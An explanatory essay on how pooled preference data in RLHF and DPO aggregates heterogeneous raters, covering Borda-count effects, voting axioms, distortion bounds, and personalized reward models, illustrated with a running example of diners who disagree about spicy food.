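Even with unlimited data, the answer that gets the highest pooled score depends on how often each alternative appears in the comparisons, as if the winner of an election depended on how often the ballot listed the losers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that this also affects direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives in the dataset, so the ranking depends on which alternatives the developer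 sampled.

Shirali and colleagues measured how much this matters using Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated a reward for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then calculated how the answers would rank if comparisons were pooled. When all four answers were sampled equally often, the third answer on the scale ranked first, although it was each group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others changed which answer the Borda count ranked first.

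Across 1,519 questions, changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 and the top answer in 136. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking. These figures come from a model of how each political group would choose, since Pew didn't ask people to compare answers in pairs. They also suggest that most rankings are stable, since no change in the sampling altered the ranking in 80% of the questions.

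Developers could try to compensate by weighting the comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions earlier work showing that a suitably reweighted Bradley–Terry fit can satisfy a condition of robustness to "clones", or near-duplicate options. But weighting can't recover information that the comparisons don't contain.

### What anonymous choices leave open

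In general, the developer can't find the true average, here −0.3, by using a cleverer formula. The following towns show why. In each town, people compare hot food with mild at the same level of freshness.

| Town | Weights on heat | Hot chosen over mild | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 diners | +1.5 for 60 people, −3 for 40 | 51% | −0.30 |
| A town of near-indifferent people | +0.04 for all 100 | 51% | +0.04 |
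| A town with a minority who love heat | +3 for 40 people, −1.3 for 60 | 51% | +0.42 |

A developer who knows only that hot food won 51% of the choices can't tell which town produced them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for people who choose without error, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any model in which the probability of a choice varies continuously with the difference in reward. If there are at least two options and two types of people, no method can learn how the options rank by average reward without some information about who made the choices.

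Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add that an even split may not reflect disagreement. It could come from undecided people answering at random, from two firm camps, or from people who would have said "neither" if the form had allowed it. If the variation is noise, the developer can average it away, but if people firmly disagree, she might do better to treat them differently. Saravanan and colleagues show that she can measure how many people have no preference by letting them abstain, and how much of the disagreement is lasting by asking the same person twice.

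Two different diners disagree about heat 50% of the time, but a diner who answers the same question twice, independently, contradicts himself only 22% of the time. In the near-indifferent town, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, so asking each person twice makes it possible to distinguish that town from the diners. Asking twice is much less useful for distinguishing the diners from the town with a minority who love heat, where people contradict themselves 24% of the time.

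Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much rewards vary between people, then correct DPO for this variation. In a small simulation, the correction brought DPO closer to the best policy. But for the diners, the same formula moves the estimated weight for heat further from the truth, from +0.04 to +0.09. The formula corrects for the spread of people's tastes, but the error here comes from the lopsided split between a smaller group with strong feelings and a larger group with weaker ones. If the developer knew there were exactly two groups, three independent answers from each diner would be enough to work out the groups' sizes and weights. Real people tend to remember what they said last time, so their answers wouldn't be fully independent.

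Another way to get several judgments from one person is to have her compare three options at once. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that such comparisons are necessary. The problem, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises it, is that binary labels can mix the preferences of different groups in a way that nobody can disentangle without further structure.

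For example, suppose half of a town prefers mild food to medium and medium to hot, while the other half has the opposite order. Each dish wins half its comparisons with each of the others. The same is true in a second town where all six possible orders are equally common. The difference between the towns would matter to a cook looking for a compromise, and it shows up when people rank all three dishes. Medium food never comes first in the first town, but it comes first a third of the time in the second.

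With enough information about the raters, it is possible to recover the average exactly, but the method is wasteful. Shirali and colleagues consider a panel with one member of each type, all comparing the same two answers. They show that if the developer keeps only the unanimous verdicts, a suitably scaled version of DPO learns the average reward. We can check this with panels of five diners, three who like heat and two who don't. The odds of a unanimous vote for hot over a unanimous vote for mild are the product of the members' individual odds, so

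$$\ln \frac{P(\text{all choose hot})}{P(\text{all choose mild})} = 3 \times 1.5 - 2 \times 3 = -1.5$$

Dividing by five gives −0.3, the correct average. But a panel is unanimous in only about one of every 150 comparisons, and the developer has to discard the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of direct methods cannot avoid this waste when there are more than three types. In an experiment with simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length answers, unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. To get these labels, the researchers had to sample the raters' choices repeatedly until they agreed. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results avoids the waste but requires more models.

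### Voting axioms

We can also judge pooled training as a voting rule, by whether it meets conditions that a reasonable rule should satisfy. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) considers two such conditions. *Pareto optimality* is the weak Pareto principle from Arrow's theorem, applied to the scores. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the scores to agree with the majority on every pair, whenever the model can produce a ranking that does.

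The fit to all six pairs of dishes fails the majority condition. Hot food wins 51% of the choices at each level of freshness. A ranking with hot above mild at each level would match the majority on every pair, but the fitted scores put mild above hot. The Borda count does satisfy Pareto optimality, so a model free to give each option any score would never rank stale food above fresh at the same level of heat.

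However, reward models have to score answers that nobody has compared, so they work from features of the answers. Ge and colleagues study models that score each answer with a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that fitting such a model by minimising a loss can violate both conditions, even if every voter's ranking also comes from a weighted sum and the voters compare all pairs equally often. This holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and, with mild exceptions, any other convex loss.

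The proof starts from three options with two features each: *a* = (2, 1), *b* = (1, 1) and *c* = (0, 0). Some voters rank them *a*, *b*, *c* and the rest rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts *b* exactly halfway between the other two, which requires a weight of zero on the second feature. Yet both groups could want slightly more of that feature while disagreeing about the first, since weights of (1, 0.1) produce the first ranking and weights of (−1, 0.1) produce the second. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the construction then adds two options that differ only minutely, and the fit ranks them in the opposite order from every voter.

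This shows that a violation is possible, not that it is common. Language models use thousands of features, and more flexible models come closer to the case where Pareto optimality holds. Ge and colleagues also describe a rule that satisfies both conditions for weighted-sum models. It compares options by majority verdicts but always respects unanimous ones. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a more practical algorithm that still produces violations, but fewer than the ordinary fit does.

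### How much average utility pooling can lose

A rule could satisfy these conditions and still serve people badly on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's *distortion* as the largest ratio, across all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A parameter β, the same for everyone, determines how strongly people's choices respond to differences in utility. If β is 5, someone choosing between an option worth 1 to them and an option worth 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

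If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options, even with unlimited data. For β = 5 this is about 2.5. To prove it, Gölz and colleagues describe a small minority who get a utility of 1 from one special option and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets nothing from the special option and a tiny utility from each of the others. If the minority is 1% of the population and β is 5, a utility of about 0.004 for the majority makes every option win exactly half of its comparisons. The special option is then worth 0.01 on average, two and a half times as much as any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it.

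Developers usually also require the trained language model to stay close to the one they started with, which can make standard RLHF perform worse. The table gives the bounds for large values of β.

| Method | Free choice among the options | Model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
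| Standard RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

The exponential case involves an option that raters see very often but that the language model can hardly ever produce. The reward model is fitted mainly to comparisons with that option, so it scores the two options the language model has to choose between less accurately. If the developer also selects pairs in a correlated way, the distortion can be unlimited for a fixed β. Nash learning avoids this by skipping the scores and looking for a mixture of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other mixture the language model is allowed to produce.

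These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller. Serving the diners hot food instead of mild yields 270 points instead of 300, a ratio of 1.1. This ratio depends on where each diner's scale starts, and adding 10 points to everyone's utilities would bring it close to 1. The theorem fixes the scale by assuming that utilities run from 0 to 1, but a person's choices can't show where their zero lies.

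Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena ranks language models with the same kind of pooled fit. In principle, the top-ranked model could therefore be considerably less useful on average than one ranked below it. The ranking may also depend on which models the site pairs most often, and the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more frequently.

### When consistency counts as strength

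The true average of −0.3 has a problem of its own, because it counts a consistent choice as a strong preference.

Suppose the 40 diners who dislike heat are twice as careful as the other 60. They would then choose as if their weight were −3 when it was only −1.5 on the scale used for the other diners. The choices would be the same, but the average weight would be 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1.5 = +0.3, so hot food would be better for the diners overall.

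How carefully people choose can also decide the result when they are evenly divided. Suppose 50 people want hot food and 50 want mild, all equally strongly. The first group reads every menu closely and chooses with a weight of +4. The second is tired and distracted and chooses with a weight of −1. Hot food wins 62.5% of the choices, and the fitted weight is +0.51. The tired group's preference counts for less because its members more often choose the food they don't want.

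The logistic curve limits this advantage because it flattens as the share of hot food choices nears 100%. The flattening also makes the fit understate real differences in strength. A weight of 3 is six times as large as a weight of 0.5, but it moves someone's choices less than four times as far from an even split. *The Sign Estimator* describes this as giving too much influence to weak or uncertain preferences and too little to strong ones.

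*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes. In its model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the evidence reaches one of two boundaries, and it tends to get there faster when the preference is stronger. If we ignore the times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. If the 100 diners behaved this way, those who dislike heat would choose between a hot dish and a mild one in about 29% less time than those who like it, because their preference is twice as strong.

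Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times are enough to estimate the average preference, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. They tested the method on simulated data and on a dataset in which people chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Its estimates approached the correct average, while a method that used only choices remained biased however much data it had.

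This is an advance on the claim that anonymous data can't reveal the average, and response times would be easy to collect. But the main analysis assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning that they are equally careful, and that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. The common unit therefore depends on assuming that people's minds work alike in these respects. When people compare two long chatbot answers, their response times also depend on things unrelated to preference, such as how fast they read.

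### Raters who guess what others want

So far, the raters have reported their own preferences. But a rater working for an AI company might reasonably think her job is to pick the answer most users would like. If all 100 diners take this view and know that most of them like heat, they will all say "hot". Their answers will be unanimous instead of split 60 to 40, and the preference for heat will look just like the preference for freshness.

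In that case the fitted weight for heat has no finite value, because a higher weight always fits unanimous choices slightly better. In practice, a few mistaken choices or a penalty on large scores would keep it finite. If half of the diners guess and the others report their own tastes, hot food wins 75% of the choices and its weight is +1.12, compared with +0.04 if everyone reports their own tastes.

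Asking people twice won't reveal the problem, since each rater gives the same guess both times. If everyone makes the same wrong guess, the data will be unanimous and wrong. Suppose the diners who dislike heat complain loudly, and everyone comes to believe that most people want mild food. The developer will then record 100 votes for mild, including 60 from people who prefer hot food.

A prediction about the majority can still be useful. People may know their neighbours well, and a developer who can afford only a few raters might learn more from what they expect others to want than from what they want themselves. But she has to know which question they were answering. Asking both questions separately would show where raters think they are unusual. If all the diners predict that the majority wants "hot" but 40 of them want "mild" themselves, she can see a disagreement that the predictions alone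 would hide.

### Features on which the options differ

If people choose only between fresh dishes, a reward model can fit their choices equally well whatever weight it gives to freshness. A training method that penalises large scores will set that weight to zero, and the resulting model will score a fish the same whether it is fresh or rotten.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined seven datasets that developers use to train language models. They distinguish *measurable* preferences, which concern features that differ between the two answers in a pair, from *expressed* preferences, which concern features that predict people's choices. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the dataset can't be used to measure a preference between the two.

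To find the measurable features, Movva and colleagues converted the difference between the two answers into a list of numbers and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to represent it with about four active features out of 32. A language model then described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. Predictions based on the features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. The estimated effects are correlations, so people may have been responding to something else that tends to accompany a feature.

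For two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, people received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a single language model write four answers with "diverse values". These answers had a fairly consistent style but differed in content, for example in whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

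| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion when asked | +11 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps over advice about mindset | +17 points |
| Community Alignment | Recommends unusual, less visited options | −7 points |
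| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

A developer might never have learned that answers about sustainability did so badly without the diversity that Zhang and colleagues asked for. But the figure of −34 points is pooled across raters, so it doesn't show whether nearly everyone disliked these answers a little or most people disliked them a lot while others wanted more of them. People may also have had nothing against sustainability but found it irrelevant to what they had asked. Varying the answers makes a preference measurable, but a developer also has to keep track of the raters to know whose preference it is.

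Movva and colleagues also found that datasets can contradict one another. Answers that complied with a violent or illegal request were 14 points less likely to win in HH-RLHF, a dataset released by Anthropic, while refusals were 31 points less likely to win in data from Chatbot Arena. Developers often combine such datasets, which makes the source of each comparison hidden context.

HH-RLHF alone contains a conflict of this kind. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested them on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the combined model.

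They then trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range was wider when the training data mixed the two goals. Judging answers by the bottom of their range reduced the rate of harmful choices to 13% in one version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A wide range is therefore a useful sign that there may be a conflict behind a score, but it isn't enough to tell whether people disagree with one another or each of them is unsure, because anonymous comparisons can look the same in both cases.

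### The pooled score as a vote

Pooled training has a good defence when one output has to serve everybody. The cook can't make one dish both hot and mild, and a company may have to choose a default answer for users it knows nothing about. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be preferable even when personalisation is possible, if a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. In these cases someone won't get what they prefer, and voting is a familiar way to decide who.

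On this view, the gap between the fitted weight of +0.04 and the average of −0.3 is not a flaw, because the average depends on comparing how strongly different people feel, which a vote doesn't require. Voting also limits any one person's influence, which is a protection as well as a loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". If 40 diners could get their way by hating hot food enough, they would have a reason to exaggerate.

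I find this convincing as a defence of voting, but pooled training is an unusual vote. Careless raters' votes count for less, and the developer can change the winner by choosing different pairs. Most raters don't know they are voting, and some may think they are predicting the result. The people who will use the system may have had no vote. A developer could fix much of this by sampling raters from the users, publishing how she selects the pairs, and telling raters whose preferences to report.

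She would also have to treat the result as a vote. A score of +0.04 for heat means that hot food narrowly won, not that people don't mind either way. Shirali and colleagues similarly say that a trained policy is a tool for making decisions and that nobody should use it to represent what a population wants. The distinction matters most when the vote doesn't bind everyone. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so it can often give the 60 hot food and the 40 mild, if it can tell them apart.

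## Reward models that describe each person by difference from others

A cook knows only that a new diner lives in town. She can safely assume that he wants fresh food, but it's harder to guess whether he wants it spicy, so she asks him to choose between a spicy dish and a mild one, both fresh.

Some reward models similarly store what people have in common in a shared part, and give each person a *user representation*, a short list of numbers or a short text that represents that person's preferences.

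### A population mean and a deviation

In the simplest version, every output *x* has a list of features φ(*x*). The population has mean weights μ on those features, and person *i* has a deviation $d_i$ from the mean:

$$r_i(x) = \phi(x)\cdot(\mu + d_i)$$

For the 100 diners, the features are freshness and heat, with mean weights of 3 and −0.3. Everyone's deviation for freshness is zero. The deviation for heat is +1.8 for the 60 diners who like it and −2.7 for the 40 who don't. The fresh, hot dish scores 3 + (−0.3 + 1.8) = 4.5 for someone who likes heat, as in the original table.

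Separating the mean from the deviations makes the description much shorter. A full table for 100 diners and four dishes has 400 utilities. If we subtract the average utility of each dish (2.7, 3, −0.3 and 0), each diner's remaining numbers are a multiple of one pattern, whether the dish is hot. The cook needs only the four averages, the pattern and one number per diner. A newcomer would have to give only that one number to a cook who already knew the mean.

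To train such a model, a developer needs to know which choices came from the same person. An anonymous code for each rater is enough.

### What the first question reveals

If the new diner picks the hot dish, Bayes' rule gives the probability that he belongs to the group that likes heat:

$$P(\text{likes heat} \mid \text{picks hot}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.818}{0.6 \times 0.818 + 0.4 \times 0.047} = 0.96$$

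If he picks the mild dish, he belongs to the group that dislikes heat with probability 0.78. The cook is less sure of his group than she would be if he picked hot, because people who like heat pick mild 18% of the time, whereas people who dislike it pick hot only 5% of the time. Her estimate of his weight on heat moves from the mean of −0.3 to +1.33 if he picks hot and to −2.00 if he picks mild.

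Before she asked, she was missing 0.97 bits of information about which group he belonged to. On average, his answer supplies 0.48 of them. Other questions are less useful:

| Question | Average information about the diner's group |
|---|---|
| Hot or mild, equally fresh | 0.48 bits |
| Fresh and hot, or stale and mild | 0.28 bits |
| Fresh and mild, or stale and hot | 0.08 bits |
| Fresh or stale, equally hot | 0 bits |

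The last question doesn't help distinguish the two groups, because both choose fresh food 95.3% of the time. On the second question, anyone who picks the stale, mild dish almost certainly dislikes heat, but only 21% of diners pick it.

Asking each diner one good question helps the cook serve what they want much more often. If she serves everyone the same level of heat, she matches what a diner would have picked about half the time. If she asks each diner once and serves what they picked, she matches their next choice 78% of the time. Knowing everyone's group would raise this to 87%. On the common scale of the original table, serving everyone mild food scores 300 points, asking once scores about 368, and knowing everyone's group scores 390.

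*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* uses a general version of this comparison to argue for personal reward models. Let *z* be the probability that a given user prefers the first of two answers. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z,\,1-z)\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[z],\,1-\mathbb{E}[z]\big)$$

The left side is the success rate of someone who knows who the user is when choosing an answer, and the right side is the success rate of someone who doesn't. The two are equal if everyone favours the same answer, so personalisation doesn't improve the success rate on freshness.

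### Learning the features from choices

The cook already knew that freshness and heat were the features that mattered. A developer usually doesn't know which features of a chatbot's answers matter, and raters may be unable to tell her. The paper's *reward-feature model* learns them from choices. Its formula is

$$r_h(x) = \phi(x)\cdot w_h$$

where $w_h$ is person *h*'s complete list of weights. It has two stages:

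1. *Training.* A language model with several outputs instead of one computes the features. The developer adjusts the features and every rater's weights together so that they predict the raters' choices.
2. *Adaptation.* For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights to a few of that user's choices. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no misleading local optima.

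The formula has no separate mean, but we can add one by including the average reward as an extra feature and fixing everybody's weight on it at 1. Without a mean, the model has to learn from each newcomer that she prefers fresh food, but it can also learn that she doesn't. In the version with one deviation per diner, no amount of evidence could change a newcomer's weight on freshness, because none of the original diners differed on it.

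According to the paper, two other groups proposed the same architecture in 2025. Bose and colleagues called it LoRe, for low-rank reward modelling, and compared it with other methods on further datasets. Shenfeld and colleagues called it reward factorisation and focused on how to fit it. They start from a singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that best summarise a large table. They choose questions for a new user by how informative they expect the answers to be, as the cook did when she asked about heat instead of freshness.

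To test the reward-feature model, the researchers simulated users with a like or dislike for each of 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length and number of adverbs. The researchers did not give the model these features, so it learned its own from about 61,000 comparisons. Given ten choices from each of 500 new users, it correctly predicted their other choices about 70% of the time.

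If each feature is equally likely to be liked or disliked, there are 13 bits to learn about a user, and ten choices can supply at most ten. These users' preferences are also unusually hard to guess, because whether someone likes long answers is unrelated to whether she likes adverbs. The model could learn from the population which features matter, but not which ones go together. That may partly explain why two large language models from 2024 did no better than chance when given the same ten choices as examples.

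A simpler method also failed. The researchers took a reward model trained on pooled choices and refitted only its last layer to each new user, which did about as well as not adapting the model at all. If a pooled model gives heat a weight of +0.04, as in the diner example, representing heat would barely have improved its predictions during training, so there may be nothing useful to refit. The developer has to keep each rater's choices separate from the start of training, not just when she adapts the model to a user.

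She also needs many raters. Let *A* be how much a model's error varies from one choice to another for the same person, and *B* how much its average error varies from person to person. With *m* raters making *n* choices each, the variance of the measured error is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{A}{n} + B\right)$$

More choices per rater shrink only the first term. If *A* and *B* are equal, 1,000 raters making one choice each give a variance about 50 times smaller than ten raters making 100 each. The researchers conclude that a fixed budget of comparisons should be spread over as many raters as possible. However, their bound concerns how well error on the training data predicts error on everyone else. A developer needs at least two choices from the same person to find out which tastes go together.

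The researchers had no data from individual people whose tastes were unknown, so they used eight or ten existing reward models as the "users", each trained on a different group's judgments, and held one out at a time. After 50 choices, the reward-feature model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. The researchers had removed examples on which two or fewer of these "users" disagreed with the majority, so the test covers only questions where personalisation could help.

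### Variational preference learning and the scale of rewards

Poddar and colleagues published an earlier method, *variational preference learning*, in 2024. An encoder network reads some of a user's past choices and produces a probability distribution over user representations. The reward model then uses a representation from that distribution. Training favours distributions that predict the user's choices but penalises those far from a prior shared by all users, so someone who has made few choices gets a representation close to the typical one.

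The representation can affect the reward in more complicated ways than a list of weights can, but this flexibility has not produced a clear advantage. In a test on raters already in the training data, the reward-feature model correctly predicted 61.61% of choices, and Poddar and colleagues had reported 61.49% for their model.

Each personal reward model has its own scale. Suppose a distracted diner has weights of 1 and 0.5 instead of 3 and 1.5. She ranks the dishes in the same order as the other diners who like heat, so a cook who makes everyone their favourite can ignore the difference. But when a language model also has to stay close to its starting point, her smaller scores lead to a smaller change, and her answers will be more generic.

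One version of variational preference learning replaces an option's raw score with the average probability that the user prefers it to an alternative, which keeps all scores between 0% and 100%. A diner who likes heat gives the fresh, hot dish 92% and the fresh, mild dish 65%, while a diner who dislikes it gives the same dishes 50% and 97%. The distracted diner would give the hot dish only 72%, so carelessness still affects the scores, but only within those bounds.

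Averaging these percentages over all 100 diners gives the same Borda scores as pooled training, so adding up personal rewards rescaled this way also amounts to a Borda count.

### Whether comparing users helps

In the models described so far, other people's choices shape the features and the prior, but the model never compares two people directly. Two methods from 2025 make this comparison explicitly. Both are designed to write a product review in the style of a particular Amazon customer.

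Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Makes You Unique*, make the comparison in text. Their method, DPL, retrieves up to eight of a customer's past reviews. For each one, it groups the product's other reviewers by how similar their reviews are, then picks four typical reviewers from groups other than the customer's. A language model describes how the customer differs from these four in writing style, emotional tone and content. It then summarises these differences together with the customer's own reviews and uses the summary to write the new review.

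Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, make the comparison in numbers instead, because a written summary can miss differences and other people's reviews take up a lot of room in a prompt. Their method, DEP, turns each review into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. If *e* is the embedding of the customer's review and $e_1, \dots, e_m$ are those of other people's reviews of the same product, the difference is

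$$e_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(e - e_j) = e - \bar{e}$$

The difference $e_{\text{diff}}$ is the deviation of *e* from a mean calculated separately for each product. A small network compresses both *e* and $e_{\text{diff}}$ and passes them to a language model as extra input. Subtracting $e_{\text{diff}}$ from *e* gives the mean, so giving the model both amounts to telling it what the average reviewer wrote.

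Both methods did better than the alternatives their developers tried, but this doesn't show that comparing people caused the improvement. DPL's margin was small. On a measure of word overlap with the customer's real review, it scored 0.3318 for books, compared with 0.3271 for the best competitor. Choosing the other reviewers at random only lowered the score to 0.3299. When the language model compared customers without being told which aspects to consider, the score was 0.3235, about the same as the 0.3238 from showing it only the customer's past reviews. The instructions about style, tone and content seem to account for much of DPL's gain. No variant kept those instructions but removed the other reviewers, which would have been the most direct test.

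The experiments on DEP come closer, because they include versions with and without the difference. The scores below use METEOR, another measure of overlap with the real review. In every case, the language model's input also included the customer's past reviews.

| Embeddings supplied | Books | Films and TV | CDs and vinyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own | 0.3110 | 0.2332 | 0.2268 |
| The difference from others | 0.2781 | 0.2128 | 0.2108 |
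| Both | 0.3156 | 0.2381 | 0.2364 |

Adding the difference helped in all three categories, though by less than 0.01. It helped more when the language model couldn't read the past reviews, raising the score for books from 0.1718 to 0.2227. The version with both also gets twice as many embeddings, so part of the gain may come from the extra input. The difference alone did worse than the customer's own embedding in all three categories, as we would expect if a deviation is hard to interpret without the mean.

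In both studies, personalisation helped customers whose reviews were far from the average more than it helped typical customers. These gains were measured against a system that knew nothing about the customer, so they don't show that comparing people helps. Personalising from each customer's own past reviews, without comparing customers, would also help unusual customers more.

These experiments also measure how well a system imitates what someone writes, which is only loosely related to what that person wants. A man who writes short, grumpy reviews may not want short, grumpy answers from a chatbot.

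### Learning the population one user at a time

A developer who launches a new service may have no raters and have to learn the population's preferences from its first users. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (October 2026) simulates this with a tutoring service. Students arrive one after another, and each asks 24 questions. For each question, the system picks two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous proof or a worked example, and the student chooses between answers in those styles. A language model plays the students, following written descriptions of their preferences.

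Besides the differences between types of student, the researchers measured two other sources of variation in how much students liked the six styles. The overall popularity of each style (the population mean) accounted for 18.0% of the variance among the students used for development and 7.1% among eight new types of student. Variation between questions within a single session accounted for 48.3% in the first group and 40.7% in the second. Some of this variation is noise in the simulation, but the same student may also want a proof of one statement and a picture for another. A representation of only which styles a student likes would not capture this, so the system also uses a score for how well each style suits the question.

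The CODuel method uses completed sessions to estimate the average student and how students vary around that average, then starts each new student from that estimate. In the table, picking two styles at random scores 0, and always showing the student's two best answers scores 100.

| Method | Eight new types of student | 350 students with mixed traits | 350 students with mixed traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
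| Same two styles for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Learn each student from scratch | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Learn the population mean, with a preset spread | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best simple rule for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

In this simulation, using other people's choices reduced regret, which measures how far the displayed answers fell short of the best ones. The reduction compared with learning from scratch grew as more students passed through, from about 15% in the first quarter of the run to about 29% in the last.

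The third row shows that knowing the mean isn't enough. For the eight new types, starting from the mean was worse than starting from nothing, probably because it pulled students towards an average that suited few of them. CODuel differs from that method in several ways, but a separate experiment tested the effect of the population's spread alone. When the researchers replaced the learned population with a single, narrowly defined type of student, regret rose by 9% to 30% on the three test groups. Describing the population with one bell curve worked as well as dividing it into several types, as long as the curve had the right width in each direction.

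All of this depends on how well the language model simulates a student. Two of the researchers checked 204 of its choices by judging which answer the described student would prefer. The model agreed with one researcher 74% of the time and with the other 73%, while the two agreed with each other 70% of the time. The researchers also point out that the teaching style a student prefers may not be the one that teaches her most.

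### Coordinates without a fixed meaning

Reading a user representation as a description of someone's values requires evidence beyond the mathematics. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* suggests such a reading, in which each learned feature can be interpreted as a criterion people use, and each weight as how much someone values that criterion.

Suppose the cook describes dishes by two other features, the sum and the difference of the original ones:

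$$g_1 = \text{fresh} + \text{hot}, \qquad g_2 = \text{fresh} - \text{hot}$$

| | Weight on fresh | Weight on hot | Weight on $g_1$ | Weight on $g_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diners who like heat | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Diners who dislike heat | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

Both descriptions give every dish the same utility for every diner, so no choice could be evidence for one over the other. But the first suggests that the diners agree about freshness and have opposite tastes in heat, while the second suggests that nobody dislikes anything and one group is indifferent to $g_1$. In general, we can transform the features by any invertible matrix and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any prediction. A training method may settle on one version, but for reasons unrelated to the diners' tastes, such as a penalty on large weights.

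The deviations also depend on who the raters were. If 95 out of 100 raters had liked heat, the mean weight would have been +1.28, and a diner with a weight of +1.5 would have looked typical rather than distinctive, with a deviation of +0.23 instead of +1.8.

A stable component that predicts choices well may still not correspond to a value. The distracted diner has smaller weights on everything, so the model would represent her as caring less about food when she is only paying less attention. People whose representations cluster together don't necessarily form a community either. The art lovers in Higashi's study who leaned away from the majority were the tail of one continuous distribution, but a program set to find two clusters would still have split that distribution in two.

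A reward model makes the same predictions in any coordinates, so a developer who only wants to predict choices can ignore the coordinates and should judge the model by its predictions for particular people. The coordinates become a problem when she uses them to explain to a user what he values, or to report which values a population holds. To support such a claim, she could change one property of an answer at a time, such as its length, and check whether people with a high weight on the feature supposed to represent that property respond differently from everyone else.

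### People unlike the raters

Starting from the population mean saves most people effort, but it can work against someone the raters don't represent. Suppose again that 95% of the raters liked heat, but 40% of the people who now come to eat dislike it. A newcomer picks the mild dish. Based on what she learned from the raters, the cook expects that most people who pick mild did so by accident, so she puts the probability that he dislikes heat at only 0.22. Her estimate of his weight on heat is +0.53, so she serves him hot food. He has to pick mild a second time before she changes her mind.

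Her reasoning would have been right if the diners had been like the raters. But they weren't, so the newcomer got the wrong dinner. A diner who likes heat would not have noticed anything wrong.

Observing more of the newcomer's choices usually solves this, unless his tastes lie outside the range the model allows. If the cook believes there are only two kinds of diner, a newcomer with a weight of +6 can pick the hottest dish every night, and her estimate of his weight will approach +1.5 but never exceed it. A bell-curve prior has no such ceiling, though it still pulls estimates for unusual people towards the middle until there is enough evidence to outweigh it.

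The tutoring simulation gives some evidence that a method for learning a group's preferences carries over to new groups better than knowledge of one group's preferences does. The researchers gave a reference system the preferences of the eight original types of student and the ability to recognise each student's type. It scored 54 when those types asked about new topics, but between 23 and 33 with new students. CODuel, which learned each population afresh, also scored 54 with the original types and fell only to between 44 and 48 with the new ones.

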